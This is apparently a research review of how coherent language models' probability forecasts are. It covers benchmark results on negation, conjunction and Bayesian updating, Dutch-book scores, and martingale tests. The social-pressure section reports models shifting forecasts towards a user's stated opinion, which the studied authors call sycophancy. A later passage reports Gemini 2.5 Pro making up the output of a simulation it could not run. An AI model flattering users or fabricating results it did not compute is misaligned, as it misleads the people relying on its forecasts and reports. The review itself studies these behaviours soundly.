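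People are incoherent too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks the "and" rule. Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed support theory to explain a wider pattern. According to the theory, people judge descriptions instead of events, and a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. They therefore give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes. The theory predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to about 100%, but that their probabilities for three or more alternatives will add up to more.

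In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments are incoherent in human-like ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out that they used only toy problems with two events, so their results give little indication of how large the errors would be on real forecasting questions.

### OpenAI's models in 2024

The first detailed measurements on such questions came in December 2024. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 tuples. For each of the ten checks, 200 tuples came from questions on Metaculus and Manifold and 300 from questions based on news articles. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 tuples per check because it was expensive to run.

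The table shows how often two of OpenAI's models broke each rule. The first figure in each cell uses the arbitrage threshold and the second uses the frequentist one. The last column comes from the benchmark of questions about events before 2028. Paleka and colleagues gave that benchmark only to GPT-4o, which they instructed to reason step by step.

| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
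|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% / 61% | 52% / 56% | 49% / 50% |
| Paraphrase | 56% / 61% | 53% / 56% | 37% / 38% |
| Consequence | 27% / 29% | 18% / 19% | 7% / 8% |
| And | 24% / 27% | 23% / 24% | 23% / 25% |
| Or | 48% / 50% | 48% / 50% | 36% / 37% |
| And-or | 65% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 46% / 49% |
| But | 60% / 79% | 63% / 80% | 58% / 81% |
| Conditional | 41% / 52% | 66% / 70% | 66% / 71% |
| Double conditional | 30% / 45% | 54% / 71% | 65% / 89% |
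| Expected evidence | 47% / 69% | 45% / 63% | 35% / 50% |
| Average score, all checks | 0.06 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.24 | 0.029 / 0.172 |

OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and Paleka and colleagues considered it one of the best reasoning models of its time. It still broke the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%, in more than half of the pairs tested. For forecasts near 50%, a pair counts as a failure at a total of about 110%, so rounding can't explain most of these failures.

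Violation rates are lowest on the consequence and "and" checks, partly because inequalities are easier to satisfy. But both models also did much better on these checks than a forecaster answering at random. The conjunction fallacy, one way to break the "and" rule, was therefore not their main weakness.

Both models broke the "or" rule more often than the "and" rule, although the two rules allow equally wide ranges. The questions may explain the difference. If two events have a 10% and a 20% chance, the forecast for "both" must lie between 0% and 10%. Since no forecast can be below 0%, it can break the rule only by being too high. The forecast for "either" must lie between 20% and 30%, so it can be too low or too high. If most of the events were unlikely, even a forecaster that handled the two words equally well would have broken the "or" rule more often.

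GPT-4o and o1-mini answered different questions, so GPT-4o's lower average scores don't show that it was more coherent. Even with the same prompt and threshold, o1-mini's violation rate on the conditional check was 41% for platform questions and 66% for news questions. With 200 tuples in one group and 300 in the other, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than nine points, but it could easily produce the six-point difference between 58% and 52% on the negation check.

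### Fifteen models and one set of stocks

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a larger comparison in which every model answered the same questions. They drew 50 trading days at random from between 15 August and 23 December 2025, and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, with dates but without the company's name. They then asked it 14 questions about the next day's return, one for every event that can be formed from the four ranges described earlier. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

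The models were:

- from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra);
- from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7;
- from other developers, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average Dutch-book profit, at 0.0021 per ticket (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. Most differences between models were too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs.

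These profits also measure how far each model's forecasts were from being coherent. On average, you could make GPT-OSS-120B's 14 forecasts coherent without moving any of them by more than about 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's would have to move by about 20 points. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, not much worse than Mistral Small 3.2. Its forecasts for the four ranges would add up to 200%, so a bettor could sell it a quarter of a ticket on each range, collect 50 cents and pay out 25.

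Even GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on some stock-days than on others. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. These profits are far too large to come from rounding. A forecaster could have got a perfect score with simple arithmetic, by counting how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, turning the counts into probabilities and adding them up as each question required. Forecasts made this way would always be coherent, even if they were poor.

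The ranking doesn't follow the models' release dates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, came first, ahead of much newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This is not surprising, because Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for most of their experiments after it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the actual returns, but this could only have helped them.

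The ranking also depends on how Andrews and Sarkar ran the models. They left each provider's reasoning settings at the default, which may allow some models much more reasoning than others. A large difference between two models could therefore come partly from the settings. They also did not test whether the order would hold with another prompt or on another subject.

### Questions that link stocks or days

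Andrews and Sarkar then gave GPT-OSS-120B questions with more complicated logic. In one experiment, the prompt showed both stocks' histories for a given day, and the model answered the 14 questions about each stock and the 16 about combinations of the two. They repeated this with the labels "A" and "B" swapped and averaged the results.

The forecasts for a single stock became less coherent when the prompt also showed the other stock's history, even though the questions were the same. Adding the 16 combinations also raised the average profit by 0.0024 (confidence interval 0.0020 to 0.0030), which is more than the model's whole score in the basic experiment.

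A profit of 0.002 per ticket corresponds to quite a small arithmetical error. Suppose the model gives stock A a 15% chance of a return below −1, and gives a 4% chance to each of the four combinations of that event with a range for stock B. The four combinations add up to 16%, one point too many. If each ticket pays $1, a bettor can sell the four combinations for 16 cents and buy the single event for 15 cents, which makes one cent on five tickets, or 0.002 per ticket.

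The researchers also asked about up to four days ahead, first about each day separately and then about combinations, such as the stock rising on both of two days. The profit again rose when they added the combinations. Comparisons between different numbers of days are less reliable, because the opening of the prompt changed too. The model's forecasts for the first day were significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two, for no obvious reason.

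Part of the increase is automatic, since adding questions can never lower the Dutch-book profit. To separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of the logical links between them, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four combinations. In the "linked" sets, the combinations paired one range for stock A with every range for stock B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of the stock A range. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination used a different range for stock A, so this constraint did not apply. The linked sets scored higher by 0.00097 on average. In a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. Both confidence intervals were well above zero.

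Andrews and Sarkar conclude that richer logical relations are associated with lower coherence. The scores do show this association, probably because the linked sets have one more equation to satisfy and so exposed more of the errors that were present in both cases. It doesn't show that the model reasoned worse about linked questions, since the model answered each question in a separate session and couldn't know which set the answer would go into. A low incoherence score on a few loosely related questions is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

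### Two, five and ten years ahead

The same method works for returns that nobody will know for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the stock's return on a single day just over two, five or ten years after the original date.

| Date of the return | Average Dutch-book profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years later | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
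| 5 years later | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years later | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The long-range forecasts were more than three times as incoherent as those for the next day. But incoherence didn't grow between two years and ten, as it might have if distance itself were the difficulty. The long-range prompt was also more complicated, because it had to rule out delisting and specify one day's return rather than the total over the intervening years. These extra instructions could explain the increase just as well as the later date. Testing this would require asking about the next day with equally complicated instructions.

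### GPT-5.1 on prediction questions

Yuan and colleagues provide the best recent measurements for a broader, less tidy range of questions than stock returns. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on questions that ForecastBench published between 10 May and 5 July 2026. The model could search the web, but only for pages published before each question was released. It answered 243 questions from prediction platforms, 1,344 generated from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, and the related questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for each of these.

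The study mainly aimed to repair incoherent forecasts, but it also reports how incoherent they were before repair. The first two rows of the table give the average squared difference between the total and 1. The third gives the average amount by which neighbouring forecasts in a chain of thresholds were out of order. The overall figure weights the two kinds of question equally.

| Rule | Platform questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
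|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Partition | 0.120 | 0.328 | 0.224 |
| Thresholds | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

Taking the square root of a squared error converts it to percentage points, which are easier to picture. A forecaster would get an overall negation error of 0.047 if every total missed 100% by about 22 points. For partitions, the equivalent miss is 47 points. The typical miss was probably smaller, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest misses.

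If the errors in separate answers were independent and equally large, the squared error of a total would grow in proportion to the number of answers in it. On platform questions, the partition error is about one and a half times the negation error, which is roughly what we would expect if a partition had three answers and a negation had two. On dataset questions, the partition error is 20 times the negation error, so a partition would need about 40 answers to explain it. The researchers' groups had only about seven questions on average, including the opposites and thresholds, so the errors in these partitions must have been larger or tended to go in the same direction. However, Yuan and colleagues had usable partitions for only 369 of their 1,587 questions, and those may have been harder than the rest.

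Repeated runs point to the same difference. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 ten times on each question and averaged the answers. This reduced the negation error from 0.047 to 0.011, but the partition error only from 0.224 to 0.176. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of the random part of a squared error and none of the constant part:

one run: constant + random

ten runs: constant + random / 10

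Solving these equations gives a constant part of about 0.007 for negation and 0.171 for partitions. Most of the negation error was therefore noise that changed from run to run, while about three-quarters of the partition error was the same in every run.

This resembles the human pattern that support theory describes, in which people do well on an event and its opposite but badly on a longer list of alternatives. The resemblance is incomplete because people's totals for a long list are too high, and a squared error doesn't show whether the models' totals are too high or too low.

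### Three models and thirty scenarios

In October 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors* reported a smaller test, based on ForecastBench questions, of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct (2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026). The researchers wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules. Negation scenarios had an event and its opposite, paraphrase scenarios had two wordings of one event, and threshold scenarios had six thresholds in order.

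When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The table gives some of Gemini's answers. The last column shows the arbitrage metric, which the study did not use.

| Rule | Questions | Forecasts | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028; someone else wins | 50%, 55% | 0.003 |
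| Negation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%, 88% | 0.079 |
| Thresholds | Russia controls at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60%, 80% | 0.049 |
| Thresholds | Nvidia's shares close below $150 on some day in 2026; below $140 | 80%, 90% | 0.020 |
| Paraphrase | Conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | 0.022 |
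| Paraphrase | Courts block new restrictions on postal ballots before the 2028 election; courts strike them down | 30%, 35% | 0.003 |

Some of these are serious contradictions, such as Gemini's two forecasts about Taiwan, which add up to 123%. But the study counts any deviation as a violation, and two of the six examples would not be violations under the threshold that Paleka and colleagues used.

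A rule with no tolerance also makes faulty questions more harmful, and a few of the scenarios are doubtful. A court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down, so the two questions about postal ballots don't describe the same event. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which could be coherent, though the study lists it as a violation. Gemini's answers are harder to justify, because striking a restriction down would also block it. In another pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on 1 January. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so the second question isn't the negation of the first.

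The models did much better when they answered the related questions one after another in a single chat. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. The study concludes that the models can apply the basic rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers. This is a weaker kind of coherence, because a model that can see its first answer only has to make the second match it. Most users ask their questions in separate chats, so the higher rates are closer to what they would encounter.

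These rates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. If a model broke a rule in five out of ten scenarios, its true rate could be from about 19% to 81%. The difference between three violations in 30 and one in 30 could easily be due to chance.

### Have forecasters become more coherent?

The headline figures can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The 58% for o1-mini includes only negation violations above a threshold, while the rates above 50% in *From Prompts to Posteriors* include violations of any size. The 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B is a profit per ticket, and the 0.047 for GPT-5.1 is a squared error.

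Some of these measures can be converted, however. In a negation check, the Dutch-book profit is half the gap between the total and 100%, and adding more questions can only raise it. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was 0.0021, so the probabilities it gave for a return falling inside and outside a range differed from a total of 100% by at most 0.4 percentage points on average. This is far better than o1-mini's result, but the tasks were very different. GPT-OSS-120B was given 60 relevant numbers and precisely worded questions, while o1-mini had to forecast news and politics.

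GPT-5.1 and o1-mini make a fairer pair, because both answered questions from prediction platforms. One study reports squared gaps and the other reports arbitrage scores, but a simple inequality connects them. Write a for F(P), b for F(not P), and g for the gap a + b − 1. The negation score derived earlier is V = −2 log(x + y), with x = √(a(1 − b)) and y = √((1 − a)b). Twice the product of two numbers is never more than the sum of their squares, so:

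2xy = 2√(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b)) ≤ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Adding x² + y² to both sides gives:

(x + y)² ≤ 1 − g²

Therefore V ≥ −log(1 − g²) ≥ g², so the average arbitrage score is at least the average squared gap.

On platform questions, o1-mini's negation score, an average squared gap, was 0.07 when rounded to two decimal places, so it was below 0.075. GPT-5.1's was 0.077. By this measure, GPT-5.1 was no more coherent on negation, although OpenAI released it more than a year later. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, different models wrote the negations, and GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question, so it may have read different articles before forecasting an event and its opposite. These differences could hide a real improvement, but the figures don't show one.

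Comparisons within a single study are safer, because all the models answer the same questions under the same scoring rule, but they don't show steady progress either. The most coherent of the fifteen models tested on stock returns was one of the older ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all contradicted themselves frequently in separate chats, although the test used ten scenarios per rule and could have missed a moderate improvement. Some recent models can be very coherent on a well-defined numerical task, but the evidence doesn't show that language models in general have become more coherent forecasters since 2023.

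The 2028 benchmark would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give the same 3,000 tuples to a current model and one from 2024, using the same prompt on the same day. Meta's Llama 3.1 models would be a convenient choice for the older model because Paleka and colleagues tested them in 2024 and anyone can still download and run them. Reusing the 2024 forecasts would be less reliable, since the news has changed the probabilities of many of the events, and contradictions are easier to detect at some probabilities than at others.

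## Do models reason coherently about conditions and hypothetical evidence?

The best recent models handle conditions almost perfectly when the question supplies the numbers, but most become less coherent when they have to judge evidence described in words. Most of the supporting experiments use constructed tasks, such as finding the fault in an invented pump. The last two studies in this section, on predictable changes in forecasts and on forecasters that read news, use questions about real events.

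### Three questions that sound alike

Let Q be the resignation of a finance minister this year, and P her government's defeat in next year's election. A tester can ask about the connection in three ways:

- How likely is P, supposing that Q happens?
- How likely is it that "if Q, then P" is true?
- How likely is P, now that Q has happened?

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. The minister resigns in 24 of them, and the government loses in 12 of those 24. The chance of defeat if she resigns is therefore 50%, regardless of what happens in the other 76 futures.

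A logician may read "if Q, then P" as the claim that Q doesn't happen without P. That claim is false only in the 12 futures where the minister resigns and the government wins anyway, so its probability is 88%. Most people use "if" to mean "suppose that", so a forecaster that answers 50% hasn't made a mistake. The difference between the two readings grows as Q becomes less likely. If Q has a 1% chance, the logician's claim is at least 99% likely to be true, whatever P is. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by writing "suppose that" and adding that the question is void if the condition fails.

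Learning that Q has happened often leads to the same answer as supposing it, but there are legitimate exceptions, described below.

### Bayes' rule as a test of four answers

Suppose a forecaster gives the government a 20% chance of losing. It gives the minister a 60% chance of resigning if the government is going to lose, and 15% if it is going to win. Out of 100 futures, the government loses in 20, and the minister resigns in 12 of those. It wins in 80, and she resigns in 12 of those too. She therefore resigns in 24 futures, half of which end in defeat, so the forecast for defeat given her resignation must be 50%. Written out, this is Bayes' rule:

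F(P | Q) = F(Q | P) × F(P) / ( F(Q | P) × F(P) + F(Q | not P) × (1 − F(P)) )

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask language models for all four numbers separately. They then calculate the left side from the three numbers on the right and compare the result with each model's direct answer.

The rule is simpler in odds, which evidence multiplies by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio:

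odds of P given Q = odds of P × F(Q | P) / F(Q | not P)

Here the odds start at 0.25, the ratio is 60% / 15% = 4, and the new odds are 1, or 50%.

Now suppose the forecaster gives only 35% for defeat given the resignation. Its estimate has then moved, in log-odds, 55% as far as its other answers require, which researchers call under-updating. A bettor can exploit this by buying one ticket on P given Q and 0.35 of a ticket on Q given not P, and selling 0.65 of a ticket on Q given P and 0.44 of a ticket on P. The profit is about 3.6 cents whatever happens. The mistake may be in another answer, because 35% would be coherent if the forecaster had given the minister a 32% chance of resigning before a defeat, instead of 60%.

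### Why today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's

Suppose that the only relevant news this year will be whether the minister resigns. By New Year's Eve, the forecaster will have moved to 50% if she resigned. If she didn't, 8 of the remaining 76 futures end in defeat, so it will have moved to 10.5%. The first case has a 24% chance and the second 76%, and the average of the two forecasts is:

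0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5% = 20%

A coherent forecaster's current forecast should equal the average it expects of its future forecasts. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the forecaster expects its forecast to average 30% by New Year's Eve, it should already say 30%, because it can predict the average effect of the news before the news arrives.

A forecast can satisfy the martingale property even if it falls far more often than it rises. Suppose a forecaster gives a volcano a 10% chance of erupting within ten months, with each month equally likely. If the first month is quiet, the forecast falls to 9.1%. If the volcano erupts that month, the forecast rises to 100%. The first outcome has a 99% chance and the second a 1% chance, so the average forecast is still 10%. A tester who only counted rises and falls would wrongly conclude that this forecaster was biased.

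For the same reason, a tester usually can't detect a violation from a single series of forecasts. A steady climb from 20% to 80% might mean the news kept getting worse for the government. The tester needs either the forecaster's own probabilities for the news, as in Bayes' rule, or many series to average.

### When learning legitimately differs from supposing

A forecaster that learns of an event usually also learns something else, such as when it happened. Suppose the minister resigns in 24 possible futures, 12 times in the spring and 12 times in December. The government loses in only 3 of the spring futures, because it has time to recover, but in 9 of the December ones.

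If the forecaster is asked in January to suppose that she will resign this year, it should still answer 50%. If it is told in April that she has resigned, it should answer 25%, because it now also knows that she resigned early in the year. A tester who compared the two answers might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had ignored the evidence, when the second answer accounts for both the resignation and its timing.

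A message reporting Q can also convey other information that is harder to spot. The source may be unreliable or may report only bad news. The tester may have chosen Q because it matters to the answer. A model may also treat a claim that conflicts with its training data as fiction. A fair comparison between supposing Q and learning Q therefore needs a message that conveys only Q.

### Answers assembled from a hidden cause

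The most detailed recent test of conditional answers is *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026). LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is developing a system called Scientist AI that can answer a question directly or by averaging its answers over several possible explanations of the evidence. The two methods agree only if the system's probabilities are coherent. Potash tested whether ordinary language models already have this kind of coherence.

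In one of his constructed tasks, three sources make conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time). The model gets information on how accurate some of their past reports were and has to infer which kind each source is. It answers these questions in separate chats. The last column gives the correct answers.

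| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 30.7% |
| Is the Vigoum Gazette careful? | 25.8% |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 74.2% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 11.4% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 37.4% |

The Gazette reported that the plant would stay open, so a closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful. The assembled answer is 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%, matching the direct answer. This is the expected evidence check from the earlier list of rules, applied to a cause the model has to infer. Potash measures the gap between the direct and assembled answers in log-odds. If a model answered 35% directly and got everything else right, the gap would be about 0.2.

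The other tasks involved diagnosing faults in machines, reading tables of counts, and judging claims made of several linked statements. They used invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Some versions gave every probability as a number, while others used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The first two columns of results cover 90 items, and the last two cover 83 cases that Potash presents in three wordings.

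| Model | Mean gap, log-odds | Mean gap, percentage points | Wording noise, log-odds | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
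| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The top two models were significantly more coherent than the bottom three, but the differences among many of the models in between were not significant. Reasoning effort also varied between models. Grok ran at low effort to save money, while GLM and DeepSeek ran at high because they had no medium setting.

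The models had more trouble with judgment than with arithmetic. On the two simplest kinds of task, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055 when the task gave every number. On the linked claims, with verbal descriptions instead of numbers, Gemini's mean gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Vague wording alone doesn't explain this, because the same two models had mean gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal descriptions of machine faults, which involved a single hidden cause with three possible values.

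The models also passed the simplest check, since their probabilities for the possible states of the hidden cause typically summed to within two percentage points of 100%. GPT-5.1's totals were much further off on the election-style partitions that Yuan and colleagues tested, but those questions were about open-ended real events and had no calculable answer.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

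Potash asks some questions in three wordings to separate lasting contradictions from random variation: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the three wordings produce the following gaps in two cases.

| Case | Gaps in the three wordings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

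The gap in case A is positive under every wording, while the gaps in case B scatter around zero. The average variance is 0.04, so the noise is √0.04, or 0.2. The averages of three wordings still contain a third of the noise variance, so the calculation subtracts it:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap)² − noise² / 3

Here the difference is 0.045 − 0.013, or about 0.032. Its square root gives a persistent gap of about 0.18. A model that is noisy but otherwise coherent should have a gap near zero.

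Noise accounted for more than half the variance in every model, so averaging over several wordings should make all of them more coherent. DeepSeek had the largest share of variance that persisted across wordings, at 44%. It was almost exact on most items and badly off on a few.

Potash contrasts GLM and Gemini, which had the same mean gap and similar noise. He concludes that GLM was mostly unstable, while Gemini's judgments really contradicted each other. The point estimates support this, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the contrast is suggestive at best. He also asked each of the three wordings only once, so the "wording noise" includes ordinary variation between runs. The wordings are close to synonyms, and a more thorough rewording might remove some of the errors he counts as persistent.

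Most of the persistent error differed from item to item, so shifting all of a model's direct answers by the same amount would not correct most of it. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its assembled ones, and Gemini's were lower. When the target was a combination of several claims, Haiku's pattern resembled the human tendency to overrate combinations, and Gemini's was the opposite.

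Potash also found that larger gaps tended to come with larger errors against the correct answer.

His conditional questions begin by asking the model to suppose that it also learns a fact from "a completely reliable check". This wording removes doubt about the source, but it mixes supposing a fact with learning it. He didn't run a version that began with "assume" instead, so the study can't show whether models treat the two differently.

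### Conditions that someone imposes

Potash also tested a fourth kind of question, which matters to anyone who uses a forecast to choose a policy. Unemployment may be likely to rise if a central bank cuts interest rates, because central banks cut rates when the economy is weak. That doesn't mean cutting rates would raise unemployment.

In his example, a laboratory charged 500 batteries, some slowly and some fast. Of the slowly charged ones, 60% kept most of their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. To find the effect of imposing slow charging on a battery picked at random, we have to weight the two lines by their shares of all 500 batteries:

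0.442 × 20.4% + 0.558 × 78.1% = 52.6%

The models were nearly perfect on these problems, which came with complete tables of counts. Only two of 70 answers were clearly inconsistent with the model's own adjustment. DeepSeek gave 67.35% instead of the correct 60.5%, and GLM gave 37.5% instead of 27.5%. Both reported the result for the batteries that the technicians chose to treat that way and ignored the production line.

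### Do models move far enough?

In the government example, the forecaster moved its probability only 55% as far as its own answers required. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, looked for the same shortfall in models trained only to continue text, not yet to answer questions. They read the probabilities directly from the models' predictions of the next words.

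One of their constructed examples is about a speaker's favourite author. The researchers measure how likely the model is to continue with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. The change in the log-odds is the observed update. They also measure how likely the model is to produce that remark when the speaker has already named one author or the other. Bayes' rule requires the update to equal the log of the ratio between these two probabilities.

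The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the updates a model makes and the updates Bayes' theorem requires, measured over 6,460 combinations of authors, remarks and similar material. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, scored 0.48, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model, with 14.8 billion, scored 0.74. Even the Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

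A model whose log-odds always moved exactly a third of the required distance would get a perfect coefficient of 1, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of observed against required updates, which should be 1. The slope was below 1 for every model, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 among the ten in their summary table.

This looks like strong evidence of under-updating, but the method may produce part of the effect. The probability of a remark is the probability of those exact words, which depends on style as well as meaning. If style adds random error to the required updates, it will flatten the slope even when the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the remarks were less likely, but left the explanation open.

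The link with model size may not hold for the models people use today. The largest models in the study had about 15 billion parameters, and none were chat models. Atwell and colleagues asked chat models for their probabilities and found that size made little difference. Fluri and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues attribute that result to Fluri and colleagues measuring the size of the errors instead of a correlation.

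### Updating through a sequence of evidence

Errors can accumulate when evidence arrives in several pieces. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests models in two constructed games. In 20 Questions, the model must identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers calculate the correct probabilities from the model's own judgments about how well each answer fits each animal, so this game tests coherence. In ProteinWorld, the model must classify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gives all the necessary statistics, so this game tests whether the model can calculate the correct answer rather than whether its own judgments are coherent.

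Without a reasoning mode, all five models tested soon departed from Bayes' rule in both games. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a program that updated correctly and chose its own questions. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability.

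Reasoning made a large difference. The three models with a reasoning mode calculated the simple ProteinWorld probabilities almost exactly when it was switched on. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent through ten answers in 20 Questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but could not run a simulation, so it made up the output of one. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

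Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, used about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. All of his models reasoned to some extent, so his finding is compatible with the results above. Together, the studies suggest that the ability to work through a problem matters a great deal for coherence, but that working for longer may add little.

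### Updating on no evidence at all

The cleanest martingale tests give the model no new information. Suppose a drug company has results from 50 patients in a trial of 100, and a model invents plausible results for the rest. The invented results add no information about the drug. They may change the model's prediction in a single run, but its average prediction over many runs should match the one it made from the 50 real results.

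Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use this example to explain why they tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. Some predictions stayed stable over short sequences the model generated but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its prediction after querying only itself.

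Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern when two small models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one chat. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the chat with a few answers the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did training the model to match its own later probabilities.

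The study used general-knowledge and reasoning questions, not forecasts. The extra training reduced drift on all three question sets, but a model can settle on a stable probability that is wrong. With five starting answers, the training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.126 to 0.085 on one set of science questions but raised it from 0.128 to 0.157 on another set.

### Social pressure as evidence

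A model may reasonably raise its forecast when a user says that an event is likely, because other people's opinions are evidence, but it shouldn't do so only to please the user. Atwell and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by comparing a prompt with no opinion, one in which a named third person expects the outcome, and one in which the user does. They used constructed evidence to test how models predicted the end of recorded conversations and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

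Every model in Atwell and colleagues' comparison moved further towards the outcome when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third person's. For Llama 3.2 3B, the extra shift was 0.62 in log-odds, enough to move a forecast from 50% to 65%. For GPT-4o mini, it was only 0.08, on top of a 0.32 shift from a third person's opinion. Atwell and colleagues regard the extra shift as sycophancy, or excessive agreement. That is the most likely explanation for the larger shifts, but a user might reasonably seem better informed than a stranger, for instance if the user took part in the conversation. Their control can't rule this out because it removes only the effect of hearing an opinion, whoever holds it.

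Sycophancy can also make a model look more coherent. If a model says 50% but its other answers imply 60%, a push from the user towards 60% removes the contradiction. Bayesian error is the typical distance between a model's stated answer and the one its other answers imply. In cases like this, GPT-4o mini's Bayesian error fell by about 10 points. It rose by about 10 points where the model had already moved too far, and the overall change was close to zero. An average coherence score could therefore fail to show the effect of social pressure.

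### Predictable changes of mind about real events

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale idea to questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, as well as to debates about values and reviews of academic papers. A second language model read the beginning and end of each answer and estimated the probability it expressed at each point. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

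change in forecast = M × first forecast + constant

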